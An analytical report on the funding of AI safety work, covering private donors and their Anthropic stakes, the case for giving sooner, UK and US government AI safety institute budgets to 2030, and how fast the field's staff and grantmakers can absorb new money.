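The amount a donor adviser directs can jump even if its own budget stays the same, because one new billionaire client can give more than all its previous clients combined. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

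Some of the $177 million added to the running total on Longview's website in the first half of 2026 was probably directed in earlier years and reported late. If Longview directed $60 million in 2025 and nearly $30 million in 2024, those two years account for the whole $89 million that the website showed for 2018 to 2025, leaving nothing for 2018 to 2023. Unless the yearly figures include a lot of money for other causes, the website was out of date at the end of 2025. Late reporting would make Manifund's current estimate of $200 million for 2026 more sensible than its earlier $350 million.

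Forecasters of 2028 funding can also count money twice when it passes through advisers. If an Anthropic employee gives $50 million through Longview or Coefficient, a forecaster who projects growth in the advisers' totals and then adds a separate estimate for giving by Anthropic's staff would include that $50 million in both. The safest method is to count money by its original source and leave advisers out of the sum.

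### The smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first expected to give $20–40 million in 2026, but its main round has already ended with $64 million of recommendations, after Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder. Tallinn's priorities are unusual for a large donor: he wants to support efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits on its development, liability laws and off-switches, as well as positive uses such as AI for healthcare.

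Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same evaluation method as SFF but aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. Manifund expects the first round to distribute $45 million. Four rounds of that size would total $180 million a year, but Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other donors would have to contribute new money for each one.

Macroscopic Ventures has said it plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2025. Its AI work covers misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and whether AI systems could have welfare that matters. It also makes for-profit investments.

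Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, has funded academic AI safety research through a $10 million programme. Manifund expects it to give $20 million in 2026. Safety is a small part of the foundation's AI giving, most of which goes to beneficial uses of AI and to making the technology more capable.

### Who bought Anthropic shares in 2021

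Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round. According to the Anthropic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic. Four of the funders described above therefore either invested in Anthropic at the start or have a main backer who did.

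Together with Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn and Moskovitz support, these funders account for about two-thirds of Manifund's total for 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the share to four-fifths. Nearly all of the field's large donors thus have some stake in the companies whose products worry them, but some depend on that stake much more than others.

Tallinn probably depends on Anthropic the most. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits the company with making him a billionaire, after Dario Amodei approached him for money in early 2021. *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), from the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, calls him Estonia's richest person and relays a Wall Street Journal profile about the billions he is earning from a technology he fears. He might have to cut his giving if Anthropic's shares collapsed, but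 he could give far more than he does now if they hold their value. Paying for SFF's whole $64 million round himself would have taken only about 3 percent of a $2 billion fortune.

Moskovitz's giving depends less on Anthropic. Fortune reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, which will reinvest the returns. At its listing, Anthropic was worth about four times as much as in February 2026, so if the vehicle kept all its shares, they were probably worth about $2 billion at the offer price. That would pay for about two years of Coefficient's AI grants at the 2026 rate, but it is small compared with the couple's $20 billion. Most of Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is also investing heavily in AI. A fall in Anthropic's value alone would barely affect his giving, but a crash across the AI industry could reduce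 it.

Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic, and its stake may be helping to fund the increase from $30 million to $100 million. Schmidt's money comes mainly from Google, so his foundation doesn't depend on Anthropic's success.

The established donors therefore give the field limited protection against a crash in AI shares. They are more independent of AI companies than their investments suggest. Tallinn has made a great deal of money from Anthropic and still wants laws and limits that could lower the value of its shares, which is evidence against the simplest worry about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna have given up personal profit from the stake they moved. Neither works at the company, and METR's rule against taking money from AI companies and their executives doesn't mention early investors.

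### New donors and company money

Two new funders on Manifund's list, the Astralis Foundation and Jan Beckers's fund, bring in money from outside the field's existing donors. Together they are expected to give $110 million in 2026, or 6 percent of the field's total. Lightcone Commons is also a new organisation, but most of its money comes from people who were already giving.

Beckers has promised funding, but the figures for Astralis, Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences are only targets, ceilings or estimates. Those four figures make up almost a quarter of the 2026 total. They may well turn out to be right, but charities can't yet use that money to hire staff.

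OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in one sale in 2025, but Manifund's list has no entry for them. Some may have given through Longview or another adviser, where outsiders can't see it. Still, this is a reason not to assume that AI wealth turns into safety grants as soon as people can sell their shares. Anthropic's staff are the better prospect because they have signed pledges and get matching shares from their employer.

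AI companies pay for very little outside research. Their main joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 and totals just over $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund*, a page by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed only part of this, and the rest came from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund has paid for two rounds of grants and will spend what remains on narrow, urgent research projects. Averaged over three years, $10 million comes to less than 0.2 percent of the field's expected funding for 2026.

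Companies have made larger pledges, such as Nvidia's $250 million of computing time for British researchers, but that pledge is in kind and covers much more than safety. Unless their giving changes, a forecast for 2030 can omit companies' cash grants to outside researchers and lose little accuracy.

### Whether donors should give sooner

Established donors have to decide whether to spend now or wait to see what Anthropic's shareholders do. Many people in the field think they should spend now. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 10 percent, but next year's by only 1 percent. The gift would probably achieve more this year, when the charity might otherwise turn down a good hire.

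Coefficient says it is also expanding so quickly because it thinks money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. Organisations need time to recruit people and make plans, so a group that starts growing in 2026 will be better able to use a large donation in 2028.

The training programme MATS is an example of what early money can do. Coefficient first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 percent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety. But Coefficient chose this example because it went well, and the growth took about seven years. An organisation founded in late 2026 will have much less time before the first large Anthropic gifts arrive.

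The argument for giving sooner depends on the new money actually arriving, and a rough calculation shows how much. Assume that every doubling of the field's yearly funding does the same amount of good, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much when the field has twice the money. Assume also that a donor who waits earns 4 percent a year on safe investments. Starting from $1.85 billion in 2026, the choice looks like this:

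| Field's funding in 2028 | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Give in 2026 | 2.5 times as much good per dollar |
| $1.85 billion | Wait until 2028 | 8 percent more |
| $1 billion | Wait until 2028 | Twice as much |

For a donor who thinks only the first and last outcomes are possible, giving in 2026 is the better bet only if the $5 billion outcome is at least 63 percent likely. A fall to $1 billion is plausible because so many of the field's donors hold AI shares. Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX Future Fund collapsed and the fund's money disappeared. Charities that hire because of a boom may have to lay those people off if funding falls, and savings outside the AI industry would then be very valuable.

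The calculation understates the case for giving sooner because it leaves out the growth that early money makes possible and assumes that research in 2028 is as useful as research in 2026. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years would reject that assumption.

Donors who hold Anthropic shares face a different choice, because waiting has been extremely profitable for them. But their shares will be worth most if Anthropic thrives, and in that case its founders and staff will also have the most to give, so the field will need Tallinn's money least. A donor who wants to keep a reserve for AI safety should therefore hold it in something other than AI shares.

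The case for giving early is also weaker than it was a year ago. In December 2025, when Anthropic's listing was a rumour, a donor who acted on it was ahead of nearly everyone. Coefficient has since tripled its AI giving, partly for this reason. If all the large funders spend earlier until a dollar does equal good in every year, a small donor gains nothing by giving early.

When to give also depends on the type of work. Anthropic's staff will probably fund a lot of technical research, so a donor who cares about that research has good reason to fund it now, before their money arrives. They probably won't fund PauseAI or similar campaigns. Those groups will probably still be short of money in 2028, so a donor who supports them loses less by spreading gifts over several years.

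Large multi-year grants avoid part of the problem. Epoch AI can hire in 2026 because it expects money through 2029. A commitment that the donor has already funded would survive a crash in share prices, but a promise to pay later from AI shares might not.

Giving by established donors may stop growing in 2027 and 2028 as new donors arrive. Some established donors will have prepaid two or three years of work in 2026, and others may step back from projects that Anthropic's staff want to support. A reasonable central assumption is that all the funders on Manifund's list except the OpenAI Foundation keep giving a combined total of about $1.6 billion a year. If Good Ventures doubled its AI grants, the total would be $2.6 billion. If it halved them because earlier grants were still paying out, the total would be $1.1 billion, even though the groups it supports might be spending more than ever.

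## Government AI safety institutes

Governments fund AI safety from taxes, so their spending doesn't rise and fall with AI share prices the way private giving does. Much of the money goes to public institutes that test AI models and study their risks. The UK and the US each announced one in November 2023, and several other countries have followed.

Public money usually takes longer to arrive than a private grant. Coefficient Giving once approved a $10 million grant in twelve days. A British department has to wait for a spending review, in which the Treasury sets budgets for several years at once. Members of Parliament then vote on each department's budget every year. According to a UK Parliament memorandum on the science department's 2025–26 budget, they also vote on how much cash the department can pay out that year. The budget and the cash limit can differ, much as a foundation's commitments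 and disbursements do, but outsiders can look up both government figures.

US federal budgets cover one year at a time. The president sends Congress a request, and the House and Senate write their own versions, then agree on a final law. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress often finishes late and passes stopgap laws that mostly hold spending at the previous year's level. According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, the president signed the 2026 law funding the US centre's parent agency on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

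Published plans cover most of the British institute's funding until March 2030, but they cover the American centre's only until 11 December 2026, when the current stopgap law expires. Neither government has to keep to its plans. A new chancellor can reopen a spending review but, unlike a private donor who changes their mind, has to do so publicly.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A few months later, then-chancellor Rachel Reeves gave it £240 million as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers fiscal years 2026–27 to 2029–30.

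If the institute's £240 million is spread evenly over the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which also gives about $80 million.

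In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This increases the £240 million settlement by half, but the effect on any one year depends on how fast the institute spends the new money. If it spreads the money over the three years from April 2027, its yearly budget rises to £100 million, or about $134 million. If it spends the money in two years, the budget rises to £120 million and then falls back to £60 million in 2029–30.

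Headlines about the Budget gave much larger figures. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British tech firms, about six times what the institute will get. Even the part of the package the Treasury labelled "AI Security" is mostly about protecting the country from biological and cyber threats. The table lists its main items in millions of pounds.

| Item in the October 2026 package | Amount | Type of count |
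|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Mostly strict |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Broad only |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | Broad only |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | 70 | Broad only |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Broad only |
| **Total** | **415** | |

A broad count of new British funding is therefore about 3.5 times as large as a strict one. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but these shouldn't count as public spending.

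The institute is large by the standards of the field. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced AI models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2026)). A budget of £60 million would be up to £600,000 for each technical employee, far more than each is likely to cost. The rest presumably pays for computing power, other staff, outside researchers and growth.

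### British grants for outside researchers

Only a small part of the British money goes to researchers outside government. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund could support 25 projects at the maximum amount. Its topics include preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure, so some grants would count as AI safety funding only under a broad definition.

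The Alignment Project, the institute's pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, is larger and fits a strict count better. Companies and private funders also pay into it, so a forecaster who has already counted the institute's budget should add only the outside contributions that don't appear in the donors' own figures.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs high-risk research, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million to look for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Spread over four years, that would be about £15 million a year, a quarter of the institute's regular budget. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that ARIA as a whole received at least £1 billion in the 2025 Spending Review. Counting all of that as AI safety funding would overstate the programme's funding by a factor of about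 17.

These programmes are too small to replace private donors. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project together have £32 million (about $43 million) for their full duration, while Redwood Research alone may receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. But public grants matter more to groups such as METR that refuse money from AI companies.

### How safe the British money is

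The institute's funding has already survived a change of prime minister. Reeves made the original settlement under Keir Starmer, and Healey added to it under Andy Burnham. This is encouraging, but both governments were Labour, so it doesn't show that the funding would survive a change of party. The next general election is due by August 2029, before the last year of the settlement ends. A new government could cut the final months of funding and would decide how much the institute gets afterwards.

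Computer Weekly reports that the government will move the institute into a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. The main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, will go to a new business department instead. Being close to the prime minister could help the institute win money and get other departments to act on its findings, but it could also leave the institute more exposed if a later prime minister cares less about AI risk. The move will make the institute's spending harder to follow for a few years, because the older figures are in the science department's accounts.

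On balance, the British government's funding settlement is firmer than most private promises. It specifies an amount and a recipient, and the government has increased it once. Anthropic's founders have promised far more money, but they have set no dates and can withdraw their pledges.

### The American centre and its budget

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Budget documents from 2026 mostly use the name CAISI.

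For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on CAISI and still follow Congress's instructions, as long as it spent the difference on other AI work. A forecaster who counts all $55 million as AI safety funding would include a lot of general research.

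Congress has given science agencies more money than the president requested, but the headline figures can be misleading. Federal Budget IQ reports that NIST's main research account grew by $392 million in fiscal 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $405.3 million of that account was for projects chosen by members of Congress, many outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

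The president asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal, who both work at NIST, say the money would pay for tests of commercial AI systems, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It would also pay for studies of advanced Chinese models and of how fast AI is progressing.

The request would give CAISI two and a half times as much money, while most of the agencies around it would shrink. NIST's laboratory programmes would lose about 14 percent. The Commerce Department as a whole would lose 12.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The proposed increase suggests that the administration doesn't want to close the centre. But the administration also wants CAISI to promote the adoption of American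 AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance", so not all of the extra money will go to safety work.

The House's version of the 2027 spending bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. The Senate's version would give all of NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither total determines how much CAISI would receive. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes both the funding levels and the rules protecting agencies as unsettled, with negotiations continuing after the November elections. If Congress passes another stopgap law, CAISI's funding will probably stay near $10 million.

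### Leadership and independence

CAISI may struggle to use a larger budget well. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. NIST's head has run the centre since then, and ABC News reports that other staff have left. The 2026 spending law requires agencies to give Congress 45 days' notice of layoffs, but it doesn't prevent resignations.

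CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The reports may still help officials, but outside researchers get less from each dollar CAISI spends when they can't read the results. A forecast that treats CAISI's budget as equal to the same amount spent on published research would therefore be too optimistic.

Critics also fear that the White House will soften or hide findings that AI companies dislike. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report there informally.

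Others think White House attention could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views could be right, since a president who relies on the centre has reason to fund it and to control what it publishes. The move slightly raises the chance of a bigger budget, but lowers the chance that the extra money will pay for the independent testing that many people in AI safety want from government.

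### Proposals that could enlarge the budgets

The most important proposal for CAISI is a bill that would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a future administration to close. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

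An authorisation lets Congress spend money on a programme but doesn't provide any. CAISI would still need an appropriation each year, which could be smaller. The $20 million is less than the $28 million the president requested for 2027, and committee members from both parties seem to expect a higher figure. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also supported an increase.

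The bill could become tied to a more contentious one. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broad AI law that would also establish CAISI. The draft would let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Supporters of state regulation may oppose it even if they want a larger CAISI. A separate bill that only establishes CAISI probably has a better chance of passing, but its supporters would have less to trade in negotiations.

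Some proposals would add far more money to a broad count of AI safety funding than to a strict one. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a bill for a $100 million trial that would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to advanced AI models for cyber defence. The $100 million is about ten times CAISI's current budget, but it would pay for using AI to protect other systems, not for making AI safe.

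The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund outside evaluators. Safety claims about AI systems currently rest on tests by the companies that build them or by firms those companies choose. A clearinghouse could help evaluators that don't want to take money from the companies they judge. It is only a think tank's proposal, so a forecast should include no funding for it until a government adopts it.

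President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" is also hard to include in safety funding totals. He announced it on 4 October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, so the name isn't evidence that the group will work on severe risks. If it mainly coordinates existing officials, it will add little to the total.

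### How much counts as strict AI safety

A strict count of AI safety funding includes the institutes' research on how AI models behave but excludes their work on ordinary crime and on promoting AI. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the British institute's new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle (2025)).

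The new name changed the emphasis, but most of this work still belongs in a strict count. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is research into the behaviour of advanced AI, even though the threat is biological. It is harder to justify including research into how criminals use today's image generators. Three-quarters is a reasonable guess for the share of the British institute's funding that belongs in a strict count, and anything from 60 to 90 percent would be defensible.

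CAISI's share is probably lower, perhaps half, because its remit also includes promoting American AI and comparing it with Chinese models. The guess for Britain affects the total much more. If the British budget is $134 million a year, changing its strict share by ten percentage points changes the total by about $13 million, which is more than CAISI's whole budget.

### What is settled and what lapses

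The table shows the money that governments have set aside for their institutes. The yearly amounts are approximate and in millions of US dollars.

| Institute | Budget | Per year | Settled until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, main settlement | £240 million over four years | 80 | March 2030 | Civil Service World, Highways Magazine |
| UK, October 2026 addition | £120 million | 54 if spread over three years | Depends on the spending plan | HM Treasury |
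| US | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026; NIST's own figure is $11.0 million | 11 | 11 December 2026 | Federal Budget IQ, Gates and Szakal |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 | 2029 | Canada's 2024 budget |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | 5 if spread over four years | Depends on the spending plan | Australian government, late 2025 |

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India also have institutes. The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare with them because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as studying advanced models. Much of its budget pays for regulation. A strict count of safety funding could include that spending as governance, although no private donor would otherwise fund it.

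In 2026, the British and American institutes have combined annual funding of about $91 million, equal to about 5 percent of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from private funders. Adding the Canadian and Australian institutes would bring the total to a little over $100 million.

### Three paths to 2030

Very little of this funding has been decided for 2030. The main British settlement ends on 31 March of that year, so the government will have to allocate new money for the other nine months. Congress will have to approve CAISI's budget several more times before then. Even if the House bill passes, its authorisation up to 2032 will only set an amount that Congress may provide.

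The table shows projected British and American budgets for 2030 in millions of US dollars. The projections assume that Britain spreads the extra £120 million over three years, bringing its yearly budget to $134 million, and that the US budget stays at $11 million. "Flat" means both budgets stay at those levels. The last column uses strict shares of three-quarters for Britain and half for the US.

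| Path | UK | US | Total | Strict AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 134 | 11 | 145 | 106 |
| Both double | 268 | 22 | 290 | 212 |
| Both fall by half | 67 | 6 | 73 | 53 |
| Extra British money ends, the rest continues | 80 | 11 | 91 | 66 |
| UK flat, CAISI gets $28 million | 134 | 28 | 162 | 115 |
| UK flat, CAISI gets $100 million | 134 | 100 | 234 | 151 |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so a flat budget would pay for somewhat less work in 2030 than in 2027. They also exclude all other countries and ARIA, which could move its Safeguarded AI money to another subject once the programme ends. They are therefore a low estimate of what governments worldwide would spend.

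The flat path is the best starting point, because Britain has just increased its institute's budget and large cuts before 2029 look unlikely. The fourth row describes the most plausible way for the total to fall, because it wouldn't require anyone to decide on a cut. The extra money would run out, and a government with other priorities could choose not to replace it.

Growth could come more suddenly than decline. If Congress approved the $100 million Obernolte proposed, CAISI alone would raise the total by more than 60 percent. Some committee members were sympathetic to his proposal, and the president's request shows some support for a larger centre. Congress might go further after a serious AI accident. But CAISI has so far received only about $10 million a year, so a central forecast should include an increase only once Congress has appropriated the money.

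Even if the two institutes' combined budget doubled, it would be small compared with private giving. Doubling would add $145 million a year, less than Coefficient's one grant of $160 million to Resolution, though that grant may cover several years. If existing funders keep giving $1.6 billion a year, the doubled budget would equal about 18 percent of that.

Manifold traders gave an 81 percent chance that national governments will together spend over $100 million a year on AI alignment by 2030. The projection's strict total on the flat path is just above that threshold, but much of it would pay for testing models, and alignment research is only one part of AI safety. If whoever resolves the question counts only alignment research, the two institutes will probably fall well short unless their budgets grow, and 81 percent looks too high.

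Most of this money is unlikely to reach charities, because the institutes spend much of it on their own staff and computing power. If the British institute gave outside researchers a fifth of a £100 million annual budget, they would get £20 million (about $27 million) a year. Only the money for outside researchers belongs in a forecast of grants, alongside funding from foundations and donors. The rest counts towards the field's total spending, and it also funds jobs for researchers whom nonprofits want to hire.

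## How fast the field can spend more

Donors may soon offer AI safety groups more money than the groups can use well. A donor can transfer $10 million in a day, but a good team of five researchers may need years to become a good team of fifty. New researchers need experienced people to guide their projects and check their results. New organisations need founders, and experiments on large models need computing power and engineers. Funders also need staff who can tell a strong proposal from a weak one.

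Organisations can always spend more by accepting worse projects. How much more the field can absorb therefore depends partly on how far its funders will let quality fall, which makes it hard to measure.

### The limit in Chuzeville's model

In the base case of Chuzeville's model, donors offer $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly. The usable amount is 4.2 times the model's 2025 baseline. The field can't use the whole $6.84 billion until 2033. By 2035 it could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what donors offer.

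Donors offer $34.2 billion from 2028 to 2032, and about $20 billion of it goes unused, so the field uses about $14.2 billion. To reach that total, capacity would have to grow about 59 percent a year from $0.92 billion in 2028. The table uses this steady rate for the years after 2028 and shows amounts in billions of dollars.

| Year | Available | Usable | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 | 5.92 |
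| 2029 | 6.84 | 1.46 | 5.38 |
| 2030 | 6.84 | 2.32 | 4.52 |
| 2031 | 6.84 | 3.68 | 3.16 |
| 2032 | 6.84 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **34.2** | **14.2** | **20.0** |

On this reconstruction, the field could use about $2.3 billion in 2030, a third of what donors offer. The backlog would reach nearly $16 billion by the end of that year.

Faster growth in capacity after 2028 reduces the backlog less than one might expect. The next table, also in billions of dollars, keeps the $6.84 billion a year and changes only the capacity.

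| Capacity | Usable in 2030 | First year the field can use everything | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.92 billion in 2028, growing 21 percent a year | 1.3 | 2039 | 44 |
| $0.92 billion in 2028, growing 59 percent a year | 2.3 | 2033 | 20 |
| $0.92 billion in 2028, doubling every year | 3.7 | 2031 | 14 |
| $1.84 billion in 2028, growing 59 percent a year | 4.6 | 2031 | 11 |

Even if capacity doubles every year, $14 billion goes unused, because most of the backlog builds up in the first two years. Starting with twice the capacity helps more, which supports the case for expanding organisations in 2026 and 2027, before the new money arrives. If donors offered $3 billion a year, the field could use all of it by 2031 on the 59 percent path, and the backlog would be only about $4.3 billion.

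The model's starting point may be too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than the model assumes the whole field can use in 2028. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Manifund's looser total for 2025 is 2.6 times Chuzeville's strict one. Dividing Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026 by 2.6 gives about $0.7 billion, which is still about twice the $0.35 billion implied by the model's growth from 2025 to 2028.

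But grants awarded in 2026 also pay for work in later years. If half of the money is for that later work, the field's actual spending is close to the model's path. So far, the surge shows that funders can commit money much faster than the model assumes. Whether organisations can spend it that fast will become clear only in 2027 and 2028.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a detailed count from September 2025, estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers before most of the recent surge in grants. Around 600 did technical research at 68 active organisations, and around 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 45. The same writer counted 400 people in 2022.

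The number of technical researchers has grown about 21 percent a year and the number of technical organisations about 24 percent, according to curves fitted to data since 2010. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is about 40 percent a year, though some of that increase may come from a more complete list. A 2022 model predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, and the new list has 620.

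The count has errors in both directions. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, though a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But it lists the British AI Security Institute with 75 people, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff alone. Another critic pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and expected such omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

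AI companies compete with nonprofits for the same people. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Nonprofits therefore can't grow much by hiring from the companies' safety teams, and doing so would leave fewer people to make the companies' own models safe.

The companies' growth shows how fast organisations can expand when they have money. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, and guessed that the whole field of research on making AI more capable was growing 30 to 40 percent a year. If OpenAI took four years to grow tenfold, its staff grew 78 percent a year, well above the 59 percent in Chuzeville's model. But OpenAI could offer shares that might make new employees rich. It could also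 hire ordinary engineers and salespeople, while a safety nonprofit often needs people with rarer skills.

### What $2 billion, $5 billion or $10 billion would require

The count includes about 110 people at the largest AI companies and 136 in government bodies, whom private donors don't pay. Excluding them leaves roughly 860 people. Dividing each 2025 funding total by 860 gives about $255,000 per person using Chuzeville's strict baseline, or $660,000 using Manifund's total.

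These amounts cover much more than salaries, including computing power, offices, training programmes and grants to academics whom the count misses. The higher figure also includes multi-year grants, so the field's real spending per person in 2025 was probably between the two figures.

The table shows how many people the field would need at each level of funding. The last column adds $1 million of computing power per person to the higher figure.

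| Yearly funding | At $255,000 per person | At $660,000 per person | At $1.66 million per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 7,800 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| $5 billion | 19,600 | 7,600 | 3,000 |
| $10 billion | 39,200 | 15,200 | 6,000 |

If the field grew 21 percent a year from 860 people, it would have about 2,200 by 2030 and could use about $1.5 billion at $660,000 per person. With 40 percent growth, it would have about 4,600 people and could use $3 billion. At either rate, a budget of $5 billion or more in 2030 would require much higher spending per person.

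Spending per person may well rise, as Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to budget more for computing power and salaries. One of its recent grants gives Epoch AI $68 million over three years. Epoch had about 25 people in the 2025 count and plans to roughly triple its capacity. If that means 75 people, the grant is about $300,000 a year for each of them. Another recent grant may give Redwood Research, which had only 10 people in the count, $35 million a year, or $3.5 million per person. Unless Redwood hires very quickly, it will have to spend much of that money on something other than researchers' time.

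Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation Resolution, allows for the risk that hiring will be slow. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on both hiring success and computing needs. About a third of the grant may therefore go unspent if Resolution grows slowly. Resolution says it will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

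### The people who choose the grants

Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they direct the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each is responsible for $31–62 million on average. At the same rate, $5 billion would require about 80 to 160 grantmakers and $10 billion about 160 to 320.

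Manifund's list gives higher staff numbers, perhaps because it includes people who support grantmakers as well as those who investigate grants. Its summer version shows 109 staff working on AI safety across 11 funders. The table combines those staff numbers with the funders' 2025 grants and the November estimates of their 2026 giving.

| Funder | Staff | Grants in 2025 | Grants per staff member | Expected 2026 giving per staff member |
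|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | 226 | 3 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | no figure | no figure | $15 million |
| Macroscopic | 8 | no figure | no figure | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | 89 | 11 | $8 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | 0 | 0 | $125 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | 0 | 0 | $23 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 27 | 14 | $10 million |
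| Manifund | 1 | 234 | 234 | $8 million |

The number of grants per person is a poor measure of how hard staff work. Manifund's average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, compared with $1.8 million at Coefficient, and other people on Manifund's platform chose many of its recipients. Coefficient has also been hiring, so dividing its 2025 grants by its 2026 staff understates its rate. The OpenAI Foundation is the outlier, at $125 million per person. Unless it hires quickly, it will have to make very large grants or let other organisations distribute its money.

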